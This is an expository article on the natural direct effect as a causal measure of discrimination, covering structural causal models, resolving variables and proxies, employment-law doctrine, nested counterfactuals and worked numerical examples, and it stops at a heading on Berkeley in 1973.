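# The natural direct effect as a measure of discrimination, and when a predictor makes it zero

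## Background: causal models, counterfactuals and predictors

The natural direct effect is a measure from causal inference, the part of statistics that studies the consequences of changing something. In studies of discrimination, it is the average amount by which a decision or prediction would change if a person's protected attribute were different while certain accepted characteristics, called resolving variables, stayed the same. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which decisions should not improperly depend. Epidemiologists and computer scientists first used the measure to separate the routes by which a treatment affects patients. It entered machine learning research because discrimination cases often depend on a similar question, whether the employer would have treated the same applicant differently if they had been of another race or sex. In *Fair Inference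 on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2018) proposed defining discrimination through causal effects of this kind and making predictions from an altered data distribution in which the unfair effect is absent or small.

All of this presupposes a causal model. Without one, the phrase "if the attribute were different" has no definite meaning.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of one equation for each variable and a probability distribution for the noise terms. Each equation computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and its own noise term, which represents all other influences that the model leaves out. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, read the equations as assignments, meaning that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, not the reverse.

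In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) illustrate the idea with a simplified model of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. Let A be the applicant's sex (0 for a woman, 1 for a man), D the department (0 for arts and humanities, 1 for sciences) and Y the decision (1 for admission). Each noise term U is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn independently of the others.

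- A = 1 if U_A < 0.5
- D = 1 if U_D < 0.5 + 0.2A
- Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + 0.7D

U_D represents the applicant's own inclination towards science, and U_Y represents the impression the applicant leaves at an interview. Half of the women and 70% of the men apply to a science department. Science departments admit 80% of their applicants, and the other departments admit 10%.

Every such model has a graph, with an arrow from each direct cause (a "parent") to the variable it helps to produce. Here the graph is A → D → Y. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, and the descendants of A are the variables that can be reached from A along such a path. The department is a mediator, a variable that A influences and that in turn influences the outcome. Most of the assumptions come from the arrows that are left out. Omitting an arrow from A to Y assumes that sex makes no difference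 among applicants to the same department with the same interview, which is a stronger claim than including the arrow, since that would only allow the committee to take sex into account. The graphs considered here contain no loops, so anyone who knows the noise terms can work out every variable in order, starting from those without parents. A setting of all the noise terms therefore represents a particular person.

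### Interventions and counterfactual outcomes

Intervening on a variable replaces its equation with a constant and leaves every other equation and all the noise unchanged. The counterfactual outcome Y(a) is the value Y would take for a given person if A were set to a.

Suppose an applicant has U_D = 0.6 and U_Y = 0.5. If we set A to 0, her U_D is above the threshold of 0.5 for choosing science, so she applies to an arts department. It rejects her because her U_Y is not below 0.1, so Y(0) = 0. If we set A to 1, the threshold for choosing science rises to 0.7. With the same inclinations and the same interview, she now applies to a science department and is admitted, so Y(1) = 1. We can observe at most one of these outcomes, because the other is contrary to fact.

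The total effect is the average of this comparison over the population, E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a′)], where a′ is the baseline value of the attribute and a is the comparison value. It includes every causal path from A to Y. In the admissions model it is 0.59 − 0.45 = 0.14. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls it the easiest causal relationship to interpret, define and estimate, since a controlled experiment can measure it by randomising A and comparing average outcomes.

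An average effect of zero can hide effects on individuals, though. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, construct a rule that depends on a fair coin U. The decision equals A if U is 1, and 1 − A if U is 0. Half of each group gets the favourable decision, so the total effect is zero, but every person would have received the opposite decision had A been different. A rule that ignored A and returned U would produce the same rates in any experiment. Claims about individuals therefore depend on the model's equations, including parts that no data can check. Loftus and colleagues accept this because an assumption that is written down can at least be criticised.

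"If A were different" can also be read without an intervention. Peña (2026), in *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects*, notes a common complaint that an intervention involves a "small miracle", because it overrides one of the model's laws. A backtracking counterfactual keeps all the equations and instead changes the noise, so that A differs because the person's background circumstances differ. Peña defines effects using this reading, and they can differ from the usual ones because the changed circumstances can also affect the outcome directly. The standard natural direct effect uses interventions and holds the noise fixed.

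### Why association is not enough

Confounders are the main obstacle to the simpler approach of comparing the groups as they appear in the data. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it can make them vary together even if neither causes the other. Loftus and colleagues give a linear case, here with relabelled coefficients. Let C be a background characteristic, and let A = αC + U_A and Y = βA + γC + U_Y, where C, U_A and U_Y are independent standard normal variables. Raising A by one unit through an intervention raises Y by β on average. In the observed data, people whose A is one unit higher have a Y that is higher by β + αγ/(1 + α²) on average. With α = 1, γ = 2 and β = 0, this difference is 1 although A has no effect on Y.

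Confounding can also hide a real effect. Nabi and Shpitser give an invented example about discrimination in hiring based on a prior conviction, which some US states forbid. Half of the people in the example are men, and 99% of the men have a criminal record, compared with 1% of the women. The chances of being hired are as follows.

| | With a record | Without a record |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.06 | 0.20 |
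| Women | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Suppose an analyst compares everyone who has a record with everyone who has none. Because the sexes are equally numerous, men make up 99% of those with a record and 1% of those without, and the hiring rates are:

- with a record: 0.99 × 0.06 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0595
- without a record: 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0515

The rates are close, and people with a record even do slightly better. Now set the record by intervention, as if an experimenter handed out convictions at random. Each group then contains men and women in equal numbers:

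- record set to "yes": 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.035
- record set to "no": 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125

A conviction cuts the chance of being hired from 12.5% to 3.5%. The raw comparison doesn't show this because it is almost entirely between men who have a record (0.06) and women who have none (0.05). These employers favour men, so the advantage of being male almost cancels the harm done by the record.

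The two calculations use the same four hiring rates and differ only in the weights. In general, with C for the confounders, the observed average is E[Y | a] = Σ E[Y | a, c] p(c | a), summed over the values c, while the average under intervention is E[Y(a)] = Σ E[Y | a, c] p(c). The second equation is the adjustment formula. It holds if each person's actual outcome equals their counterfactual outcome for their actual value of A, and if A is independent of the counterfactual outcomes among people with the same C. In the hiring example it holds because Nabi and Shpitser stipulate that nothing besides gender matters. In real data these conditions may not hold, and adding more recorded features to the analysis does not always solve the problem, since some confounders go unmeasured.

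Researchers can sometimes carry out the intervention in practice. *The Effect of Criminal Records on Access to Employment* describes a field experiment in New Jersey and New York City in which researchers sent nearly 15,000 online job applications from fictitious young men, half of whom were randomly assigned a felony conviction. Randomisation breaks any link between the record and the applicant's other characteristics, so there is no need to adjust for confounders.

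Even a correct total effect does not show how the effect arises. Plečko and Bareinboim compare their admissions model with a second one, in which the last equation becomes Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + 0.14A. Men's admission rate again exceeds women's by 14 percentage points, and the total effect is again 0.14. But in the second model the committee considers sex and ignores the department, whereas in the original it never considers sex and the whole gap arises from the choice of department. A court would presumably want to know which model described the case before it.

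### Adding a predictor to the graph

So far Y has been a recorded outcome that people or institutions brought about. A predictor, written Ŷ, is a fixed function of a person's recorded features that outputs a score or a decision. It fits easily into a causal model because running the function is a process that turns inputs into an output, and changing an input can change the output. Kilbertus and colleagues model the predictor as a variable that has its inputs as parents and has no children. Its equation needs no noise term. It is also usually the equation known most exactly in the model, because the developers have it on file.

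The arrows into Ŷ need not match the arrows into Y. For this reason, *Estimation of interventional effects of features on prediction* (2017) treats a prediction model as a new data-generating process. Developers choose features for accuracy, and an effect of Y can predict Y very well. For example, infection causes fever, but in a program that predicts infection from temperature, fever causes the prediction. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, write two structural models, one for the process behind the data and one for the prediction algorithm.

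A can therefore affect Y without affecting Ŷ, or affect Ŷ without affecting Y. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) points out that even if the world is unfair, in that A causes Y, the designer can still build a predictor that A does not affect. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, illustrate the reverse with a music course in which women and men have the same musical aptitude and pass the final test Y at the same rate. The predictor has only the result of an initial test, which 100% of high-aptitude men, 90% of high-aptitude women and 5% of low-aptitude students of either sex pass. The rule that gives the fewest wrong pass-or-fail predictions is to repeat the initial result. It predicts a pass for 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women, so sex has an effect of five percentage points on Ŷ and none on Y.

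A predictor can change the route an effect takes as well as its size. In another example from Ashurst and colleagues, human reviewers score job applicants. They give 5 points for a degree in either mathematics or statistics, then add a point for men and subtract one for women. A model trained to predict these scores from the degree alone gives mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4, because 80% of the mathematicians are men and 80% of the statisticians are women. Sex directly changes the reviewers' scores by 2 points, but it changes the model's scores by 0.72 points on average, entirely through the degree.

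Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) prove in *Mind the Gap* that the two effects agree for a yes-or-no outcome when the score is the exact probability of Y given the protected attribute, the confounders and the mediators, and there is no hidden confounding. This agreement can break when scores are turned into decisions. In their hiring example, a company has hired 49% of female and 51% of male applicants, and the correct scores are 0.49 and 0.51. If the company accepts everyone who scores at least one half, it hires every man and no woman, so a gap of 2 percentage points in Y becomes a gap of 100 percentage points in Ŷ.

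### A running example

A small linear model will serve for most of the calculations to come. The protected attribute A equals 0 or 1, with 0 as the baseline, and the other variables follow these equations:

- R = 2A + U1
- X = 3A + R + U2
- Ŷ = λA + R + 0.5X

R is the score on a job-related test. X is a proxy, a feature that is influenced by A or closely tied to it and that nobody accepts as a justification. λ (lambda) is the predictor's direct weight on A. The noise terms U1 and U2 have mean zero and are independent of A and of each other.

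Four directed paths lead from A to the prediction Ŷ. The direct path, A → Ŷ, exists only if λ is not zero. The second, A → R → Ŷ, goes through the test score, and the third, A → X → Ŷ, goes through the proxy. The fourth, A → R → X → Ŷ, goes through both, because the test score also affects the proxy.

To find the total effect, substitute until only A and the noise remain. The proxy becomes X = 3A + (2A + U1) + U2 = 5A + U1 + U2. Putting this and the equation for R into the predictor gives

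Ŷ = λA + (2A + U1) + 0.5(5A + U1 + U2) = (λ + 4.5)A + 1.5U1 + 0.5U2.

For λ = 0 the total effect E[Ŷ(1)] − E[Ŷ(0)] is therefore 4.5. Because the model is linear, changing A from 0 to 1 raises everyone's prediction by the same amount. For example, someone with U1 = 1 and U2 = −2 has R = 1, X = −1 and a prediction of 0.5 when A is 0. When A is 1, they have R = 3, X = 4 and a prediction of 5.

With λ = 0, the predictor does not take A as an input. Leaving out the protected attribute, a policy called fairness through unawareness, removes one arrow from the graph but leaves the other three paths in place. The observed gap between the groups equals the total effect of 4.5 here only because the noise is independent of A. If a common cause of A and U1 made U1 higher by 1 on average in the group with A = 1, the observed gap would be 6, but the total effect would still be 4.5.

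## Resolving variables: which influences count as discrimination

In the running example with λ = 0, three paths produce the 4.5-point effect. Whether the effect amounts to discrimination depends on which of those paths are acceptable, and somebody has to decide this before measuring anything.

American courts have faced the same choice. Cathy Carson, who is white, sued Bethlehem Steel for race discrimination after she was fired, although the supervisor who fired her and the employee who replaced her were also white. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against her. The judges wrote that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way towards someone of a different race if "everything else had remained the same". Nabi and Shpitser, who quote the phrase as "had been the same", interpret it as describing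 the natural direct effect, with job-relevant characteristics held fixed.

But the judges did not spell out what "everything else" includes, and in the running example the answer decides the result.

- If both the test score R and the proxy X stay fixed, the prediction does not change at all.
- If only R stays fixed, X rises by 3 and the prediction by 1.5.
- If nothing stays fixed, the prediction rises by the full 4.5.

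The court's illustration has the same gap. It imagined an employer that keeps white workers who rank in the top half of the staff but keeps black workers only if they rank in the top quarter. A black worker at the 60th percentile loses a job that a white worker with the same rank would keep, which is discrimination. But if the employer keeps everyone in the top half and supervisors give black workers lower ratings for the same work, comparing workers of equal rank would not reveal the discrimination. It appears only if rank is allowed to change with race.

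### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus and colleagues make this choice explicit by labelling some variables as resolving. A resolving variable is any variable in the causal graph that A influences in a manner "we accept as non-discriminatory". It blocks a directed path if it lies between the path's two ends. A variable V exhibits unresolved discrimination if V is not resolving and at least one directed path from A to V is unblocked.

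In the running example, let the test score R be the only resolving variable. It blocks A → R → Ŷ and A → R → X → Ŷ. Nothing blocks A → X → Ŷ, so the prediction exhibits unresolved discrimination even though the predictor ignores A. The definition depends only on whether an unblocked path exists, however much influence it carries. A predictor with λ = −1.5 would exactly offset the influence through the proxy X, but it would still exhibit unresolved discrimination, along both A → X → Ŷ and A → Ŷ.

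Two extreme choices of resolving variables give causal counterparts of familiar statistical criteria. If no variable is resolving, A may not influence the prediction at all. This corresponds to demographic parity, which requires predictions to be statistically independent of A. If the recorded outcome Y is the only resolving variable, A may influence the prediction only through Y. This corresponds to equalized odds, which requires a predictor to have the same error rates in every group. The causal versions are more lenient in one respect, because they allow a statistical association that comes from a confounder.

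Kilbertus and colleagues call this the skeptic's viewpoint, in which every path from A is suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it. They also formalise a benevolent viewpoint, which accepts every path except those through a proxy, such as a name or the language a family speaks at home. A variable that is not itself a proxy exhibits potential proxy discrimination if a directed path from A reaches it through a proxy. They call it "potential" because a predictor's direct use of a proxy can cancel the proxy's influence on other features. A predictor exhibits actual proxy discrimination if intervening to change the proxy changes the distribution of predictions. The predictor in the running example exhibits actual proxy discrimination, since each unit added to X adds half a point to Ŷ.

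Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, also list the forbidden variables instead of the permitted ones. They call these redlining attributes, after the practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighbourhoods, and define them as features whose use in a decision has no objective justification. In their loan example, race affects the decision directly and also through the applicant's Zip code and income. They classify the direct path as direct discrimination, the Zip code path as indirect discrimination and the income path as explainable, because a bank can reasonably refuse a loan to someone who earns too little to repay it.

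The three conventions agree on simple cases and disagree on others. Here R is a resolving variable and X is a proxy or redlining attribute.

| Path | Unresolved discrimination | Potential proxy discrimination | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → Ŷ | counts | does not count | counts |
| A → R → Ŷ | does not count | does not count | does not count |
| A → X → Ŷ | counts | counts | counts |
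| A → R → X → Ŷ | does not count | counts | counts |
| through a feature nobody has classified | counts | does not count | does not count |

Paths that contain both kinds of variable are common. If segregated housing holds down the earnings of some applicants, then race → Zip code → income → loan contains the Zip code, which has no justification, and income, which has a good one. Zhang and colleagues count the whole path as discriminatory because it passes through the Zip code, whereas the skeptic does not, because income resolves it. The treatment of unclassified features matters even more when a predictor has hundreds of inputs, because few people will go through them one by one. Influence through an unexamined feature counts as discrimination under the skeptic's rule but not under the other two.

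### Why data cannot always settle the matter

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even when everyone agrees on the resolving variables, no criterion based only on the observed distribution can determine in general whether a predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination, however much data is available. This is true even for the most accurate possible predictor.

Their proof builds on two invented cases from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). In both, A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y is 1 for borrowers who repay and −1 for those who don't. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a number into a probability.

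- *Income case.* Group membership affects income, and the chance of repaying depends on income alone. Income, in suitable units, follows a normal distribution with variance 1. Its mean is A + 1 with probability σ(2A) and A − 1 otherwise. The chance of repaying is σ(2 × income), so the best score is simply income.
- *Profiling case.* Group membership affects repayment by some other route, and the chance of repaying is σ(2A). The lender sees a financial record equal to Y plus standard normal noise. The best score is the record plus A, which means that the lender adds a point for members of one group and subtracts a point for members of the other.

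A lender that uses income and one that adjusts scores by group can produce the same joint distribution of scores, outcomes and group memberships. In both cases, the score for borrowers with A = 1 has mean 2 with probability 0.88 and mean 0 with probability 0.12, and a borrower with a score of 0.5 repays with probability 0.73, whatever their group. An auditor with these data for a million borrowers could not tell which lender had produced them. But if income is a resolving variable, the income score exhibits no unresolved discrimination, while the profiling score does. Adding the features to the audit would not help, because Kilbertus and colleagues set them up to match as well.

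In the profiling case, the score that satisfies equalized odds is the financial record alone, which seems right. In the income case, it is income minus A, so the lender has to start adjusting scores by group to satisfy the criterion, which is a strange requirement.

The theorem shows only that data cannot always reveal whether there is unresolved discrimination. The two cases have different graphs, and their distributions are the same only because of the exact form of the equations. Researchers often rule out such coincidences by assuming faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the graph requires it. Under that assumption, data can sometimes settle the question. But Kilbertus and colleagues argue that designing predictors naturally leads to violations of faithfulness. An auditor of a deployed system therefore needs to know which inputs the system uses, where they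 come from, and what it outputs.

### Business necessity

Under the doctrine of disparate impact in US employment law, a rule that never mentions race or sex can still be unlawful if it excludes one group disproportionately. The employer can defend the rule by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. This defence is a way of accepting a path, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the path accepted, as the skeptic would. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, as the law firm Hinshaw explains in *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability*.

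In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the best-known case, the company required a high school diploma for its better-paid jobs, and fewer black applicants had one. The Supreme Court held that business necessity did not justify the requirement. The graph, race → diploma → job, has the same shape as sex → department → admission, where many people accept that the influence through department is not discrimination.

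In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) translate business necessity into a list of causal pathways, each marked as allowed or not. Earlier work required the effect along a forbidden pathway to be zero and left allowed pathways unrestricted. Plečko and Bareinboim add that the attribute's effect on the prediction along an allowed pathway should equal its effect on the real outcome along the same pathway. Otherwise, a bank could justify using income and then give it three times the weight that actual repayment supports. This would disadvantage poorer groups, but the bank would still pass a test of only the forbidden pathways.

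How much justification a path needs is now in dispute. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that business necessity "is not a high bar" and that an employer need only show a practice to be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, asks a stricter question of any screening device, "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. The difference matters for machine learning because a trained model gives weight to a feature that improves its predictions, so nearly every input is "helpful" in some sense, possibly including the Zip code. On a lenient reading, a redlining attribute could become a resolving variable without any change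 to the graph or the data.

A 2025 executive order also directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order cannot change the statute, as the law firm Taft notes in *Executive Order 14281*, and workers can still bring such claims.

### Three hard cases

Nabi and Shpitser point out that a fitness test may be appropriate for construction work but not for accounting. The path sex → test result → hiring could be numerically identical in both settings, yet acceptable in construction and discriminatory in accounting. The law firm Parsons Behle (2026) gives a similar legal example of a requirement to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude more women than men and is unlawful unless business necessity justifies it. On a building site where loads never exceed 50 pounds, the ability to lift 50 pounds is a plausible resolving variable, but the result of a 100-pound test is not.

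Nabi and Shpitser add a second mediator, the applicant's number of children, which they say should not influence hiring. Suppose caring for children leaves some applicants less time to train for the test. The path from sex through children and the test result to hiring again contains both a variable that should not influence hiring and one that may. If we call the test "resolving", we accept that path too.

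Kilbertus and colleagues use the choice of department as their main example of a resolving variable. At Berkeley in 1973, women had a lower admission rate than men overall, but generally not within departments. Accepting the department as an explanation assumes that the university wasn't to blame for applicants' preferences. Peter Bickel and colleagues, who wrote the original study, blamed earlier schooling and socialisation, which they thought had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. The same data would also fit other explanations, such as a department advertising in a way that put women off, or treating its female students badly enough that others heard about it.

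The right label also depends on whose conduct is being examined. An admissions committee can reasonably say that it did not choose the applicants' departments, because they chose before it received their applications. But the university decides how many places each department has. If it had cut places in the fields that women preferred, it would have disadvantaged them through their choice of department. A graph with one set of variables per applicant has no variable for that policy.

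A person's criminal record depends on what they did and on how closely the police were watching. Suppose everyone in two neighbourhoods commits four offences, and the police secure convictions for a quarter of the offences in the first neighbourhood and half in the second. Residents then average one conviction in the first and two in the second. A risk score that adds 10 points per conviction will be 10 points higher on average in the second neighbourhood, even though people in both behaved identically. If race affects where people live and convictions are a resolving variable, the measured discrimination is zero.

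To accept the influence of conduct but reject that of unequal policing, we would have to label only the number of offences actually committed as resolving. Courts and police forces don't have that number, so convictions are harder to deal with than the strength test, where an employer could at least replace a bad measure with a better one.

Researchers have treated convictions in opposite ways. Nabi and Shpitser studied COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, and assumed "for illustration" that using prior convictions is fair. Plečko and Bareinboim say race may affect the conviction record because of bias in policing and criminal justice, and in their main example they suppose that a court has disallowed its use. In hiring, the EEOC has revoked its Obama-era guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records (Law360, *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal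 History Guidance*).

### Who chooses, and what the choice can hide

These cases support the general objection that a mediator can carry an injustice of its own, and labeling it as resolving removes that injustice from the measurement. Employers and developers are often best placed to choose the labels because they know the data, but they also want the measured discrimination to be small. Each variable they add to R excludes more paths from the effect.

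In the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, the estimated disparity depended on which characteristics the experts adjusted for. Peter Arcidiacono, the plaintiffs' expert, modelled past decisions and gave the example of a male Asian American applicant with a 25% chance of admission, whose chance would be 36% if he were white and otherwise the same. David Card, Harvard's expert, used a different set of characteristics, which included interview performance, and the disparity disappeared. Both fitted statistical models and did not measure causal effects, but they still had to decide which influences count as discrimination. If race influences how interviewers rate applicants, adjusting for the ratings hides part of the discrimination the plaintiffs alleged. But if the ratings are sound, leaving them out produces a disparity that the admissions office did not cause.

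Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of discriminatory paths "domain specific" and judge any proposal by human intuition. This seems right for the construction firm and the accounting firm, since no formula could have distinguished them. Intuition helps less with prior convictions, where people disagree because they view the police differently. A causal graph helps modestly here by letting a critic point to a particular variable and demand a reason for accepting it. Kilbertus and colleagues concede that judging every path separately would be better in principle, but they find it tedious in practice and label whole variables instead. That shortcut causes a problem for convictions, because a single variable combines conduct with policing.

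A more practical reply is to shrink the set R and compute the effect again. Plečko and Bareinboim analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. They found that if white defendants were non-white but kept the same offence history and current charge, the rate at which COMPAS predicted reoffending would rise by about 6 percentage points. Letting the history and charge respond to race as well would add another 7.7 points. Someone who accepts these mediators as resolving variables would therefore count 6 points as discrimination, while someone who rejects them would count nearly 14. According to Nabi and Shpitser, COMPAS does not use race as an input, so the 6-point effect presumably reaches the score through features that are missing from the public data.

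They also built new predictors under four choices of which variables to accept. When they accepted none, the gap between the groups' predictions was smallest, but the reoffending rates at a given score differed most between the groups. When they accepted both the demographic variables and the mediators, the pattern reversed and accuracy was higher.

Recomputing the effect for different sets R does not show which set is right, and it is possible only for recorded variables. A smaller R also does not always give a larger effect. If an employer marks women down by 2 points directly, while a test on which women do better raises their average by 2 points, the effect is −2 with the test as a resolving variable and zero without it. In this case, accepting no mediator looks like the stricter choice but fails to detect the discrimination.

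## The natural direct effect: definition and a worked case

To measure that employer's markdown without the offsetting effect of the test, we have to change each applicant's sex while leaving their test score unchanged. This is simple arithmetic in a small example, but a general definition also has to cover cases where people have different scores, the size of the markdown depends on the score, or changing sex also changes other features.

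### Building the nested counterfactual

The definition rests on a quantity written Y(a, R(a′)). For one person, we obtain it in three steps.

1. Set A to the baseline value a′, let the resolving variable respond, and write down its value, R(a′).
2. Go back to the start with the same noise terms. Set A to a, and set R to the value written down in step 1, overriding R's own equation.
3. Let every other variable respond to these two settings, and read off Y.

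Y(a, R(a′)) is a nested counterfactual because it contains another counterfactual, R(a′). Each person has their own value of R(a′), whereas in Y(a, r) the analyst chooses a single number r for everyone.

With λ = 0, the person from the running example with U1 = 1 and U2 = −2 has a test score R of 1 when A = 0. If A is changed to 1 but the score is kept at 1, the proxy becomes X = 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, and the prediction is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. This lies between the person's earlier predictions of 0.5, with A at 0 throughout, and 5, with A at 1 throughout.

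Nobody can observe Y(a, R(a′)) directly when a and a′ differ. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) describes the experiment that would reveal it. The experimenter would withhold a treatment, record the mediator, return each subject to their earlier state, and then give the treatment while forcing the mediator to its recorded value. Returning subjects to their earlier state is usually impossible, most obviously when the outcome is death. Estimating the average of Y(a, R(a′)) therefore requires further assumptions.

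### The direct effect, the indirect effect and their sum

The natural direct effect (NDE) and the natural indirect effect (NIE) of changing A from a′ to a are

NDE = E[Y(a, R(a′))] − E[Y(a′)]

NIE = E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, R(a′))]

Setting R to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing, so Y(a′) equals Y(a′, R(a′)) and Y(a) equals Y(a, R(a)). The NDE is the effect of switching A from a′ to a while R keeps its baseline value, R(a′). The NIE is the effect of then changing R from R(a′) to R(a). When we add the two, E[Y(a, R(a′))] cancels, leaving the total effect, E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a′)]. The proof does not assume linear equations or restrict how A and R interact.

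In the running example with λ = 0, Ŷ(0) = 1.5U1 + 0.5U2 and the total effect is 4.5. With A = 1 but R kept at U1, the proxy is X = 3 + U1 + U2, so Ŷ(1, R(0)) = 1.5 + 1.5U1 + 0.5U2. Subtracting Ŷ(0) gives an NDE of 1.5, and the NIE is 4.5 − 1.5 = 3. Of those 3 points, 2 come through A → R → Ŷ and 1 comes through A → R → X → Ŷ.

The NDE is 1.5 even though this predictor does not take A as an input. "Direct" means "bypassing R", so influence through the proxy, along the path A → X → Ŷ, counts as direct. The path A → R → X → Ŷ counts as indirect because R is held at its baseline value, so no change reaches X through it. This agrees with the skeptic's rule of Kilbertus and colleagues. If the predictor gives A a nonzero weight λ, the NDE becomes λ + 1.5.

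The word "direct" can mislead, because many authors use it for the single arrow from A to the outcome. Pearl mostly takes the mediator to be the set of all variables between cause and outcome. If we did the same here and held both R and X at their baseline values, the NDE would be zero. An auditor who reports "no direct effect" may therefore mean that the predictor doesn't use A, or that A has no effect on the prediction except through the test score. To tell which, readers need the list of variables held at baseline.

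### Where the definition came from

The idea began in epidemiology. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, wanted to separate an exposure's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. They showed that adjusting for the intermediate variable, the usual method at the time, can give biased estimates. In Robins and Richardson's example, the exposure is smoking, the intermediate variable is high blood pressure, and the outcome is heart attacks. The direct effect is the change in heart attacks that smoking would cause if each person's blood pressure stayed as it would have been without smoking.

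Robins and Greenland called this the "pure" direct effect. Pearl adopted the definition in 2001 and renamed the effect "natural", because each person's mediator takes the value it would naturally have at baseline. He also linked it to employment law, quoting the *Carson* ruling and describing his formula as a literal translation of the court's test.

He also gave the NDE a practical interpretation. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and aspirin changes how well the drug works. A manufacturer that plans to remove the side effect wants to know whether the drug will still work. Patients would then take as much aspirin as they do without the drug, an amount that varies from person to person, so the NDE is the relevant quantity. In hiring, with men as the baseline, the NDE is how much men's hiring would change if employers treated their applications as though they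 came from women.

### Controlled direct effects

The controlled direct effect sets the resolving variable to one value r for everyone:

CDE(r) = E[Y(a, r)] − E[Y(a′, r)]

There is one such effect for every value r. An experimenter who can randomise both A and R can measure all of them, but not the NDE. In the running example, CDE(r) is 1.5 for every r, the same as the NDE, because the equations are linear and the effect of A does not depend on the test score.

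The natural and controlled direct effects differ when A and R interact. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only if treated and is helped by the treatment only when taking aspirin. Without treatment this patient takes no aspirin, so giving the treatment without aspirin does nothing, and the natural direct effect is zero. If everyone must take aspirin, the treatment works, and the controlled direct effect is positive.

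Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect does not, in general, give an indirect effect. Suppose that Pearl's patient recovers (scored as 1) when treated and does not recover (scored as 0) otherwise. The total effect is 1, and so is the controlled direct effect with aspirin. The difference is zero, even though the treatment needs aspirin to work and makes this patient take it. With the natural effects, the whole change is indirect. Pearl notes that the indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding variables constant cannot switch off a direct arrow.

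The list of controlled effects is better than the single NDE for detecting discrimination. As Robins and Richardson observe, a nonzero CDE(r) at any value r implies a causal path that avoids R. The NDE averages over the values of R, so effects in opposite directions can offset each other.

### Effects within a subgroup

The NDE averages over the whole population. In 2018 Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim proposed averaging the same comparison over people who share a value of the protected attribute, for example E[Y(a, R(a′)) − Y(a′) | A = a]. The two averages can differ if a background covariate varies with A. Suppose an employer directly lowers black applicants' chances by 10 percentage points in one region and raises them by 10 points in another, and half of all applicants come from each region. The NDE of being black rather than white is zero. But if 80% of the black applicants come from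 the first region, the average effect among black applicants is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 10 = −6 points. A court hearing a claim by black applicants would probably care more about this average than about the NDE.

Plečko and Bareinboim order such measures by how narrowly they define the group, from the whole population, to people who share certain covariates, to a single person. The group can also depend on the outcome. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, give the example of the probability that a white applicant who was hired would still have been hired if they had been non-white.

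Another version, which Robins and Richardson call the principal stratum direct effect, averages only over people whose resolving variable R would be the same under a and a′. In an admissions case, it would cover only applicants who would choose the same department whichever sex they were. It avoids nested counterfactuals because R doesn't change for these people. But nobody can tell from the data who belongs to the group, and the group may be empty. In the running example, A raises everyone's test score by 2, so the group is empty and the effect is undefined.

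### Differences and odds ratios

All the effects so far are differences between averages. For a yes-or-no outcome the averages are probabilities, and researchers often compare odds instead. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). If p₁ is the probability that Y(a, R(a′)) = 1 and p₀ is the probability that Y(a′) = 1, the direct effect on the odds-ratio scale is

[p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)]

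The odds ratio is 1 exactly when the difference is 0, and either value means there is no average effect. Effects of the same size on the difference scale can have different odds ratios. A rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 50% to 52% are both differences of 2 points, but the odds ratios are 3.06 and 1.08. The direct and indirect odds ratios multiply to give the total odds ratio, whereas the differences add. The odds of Y(a, R(a′)) cancel in the product, just as its probability cancels in the sum.

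Nabi and Shpitser use the odds-ratio scale for binary outcomes. It suits the logistic models that many analysts fit, but the odds ratio can change when groups are pooled, even if it is the same in each group. Suppose two departments are equally large and sex has no influence on which one people choose. One admits 20% of women and 50% of men, and the other admits 50% of women and 80% of men. The odds ratio is 4 in each department, but the overall admission rates are 35% and 65%, which give an odds ratio of about 3.45. On the difference scale, the gap is 30 percentage points both in each department and overall.

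### Berkeley in 1973

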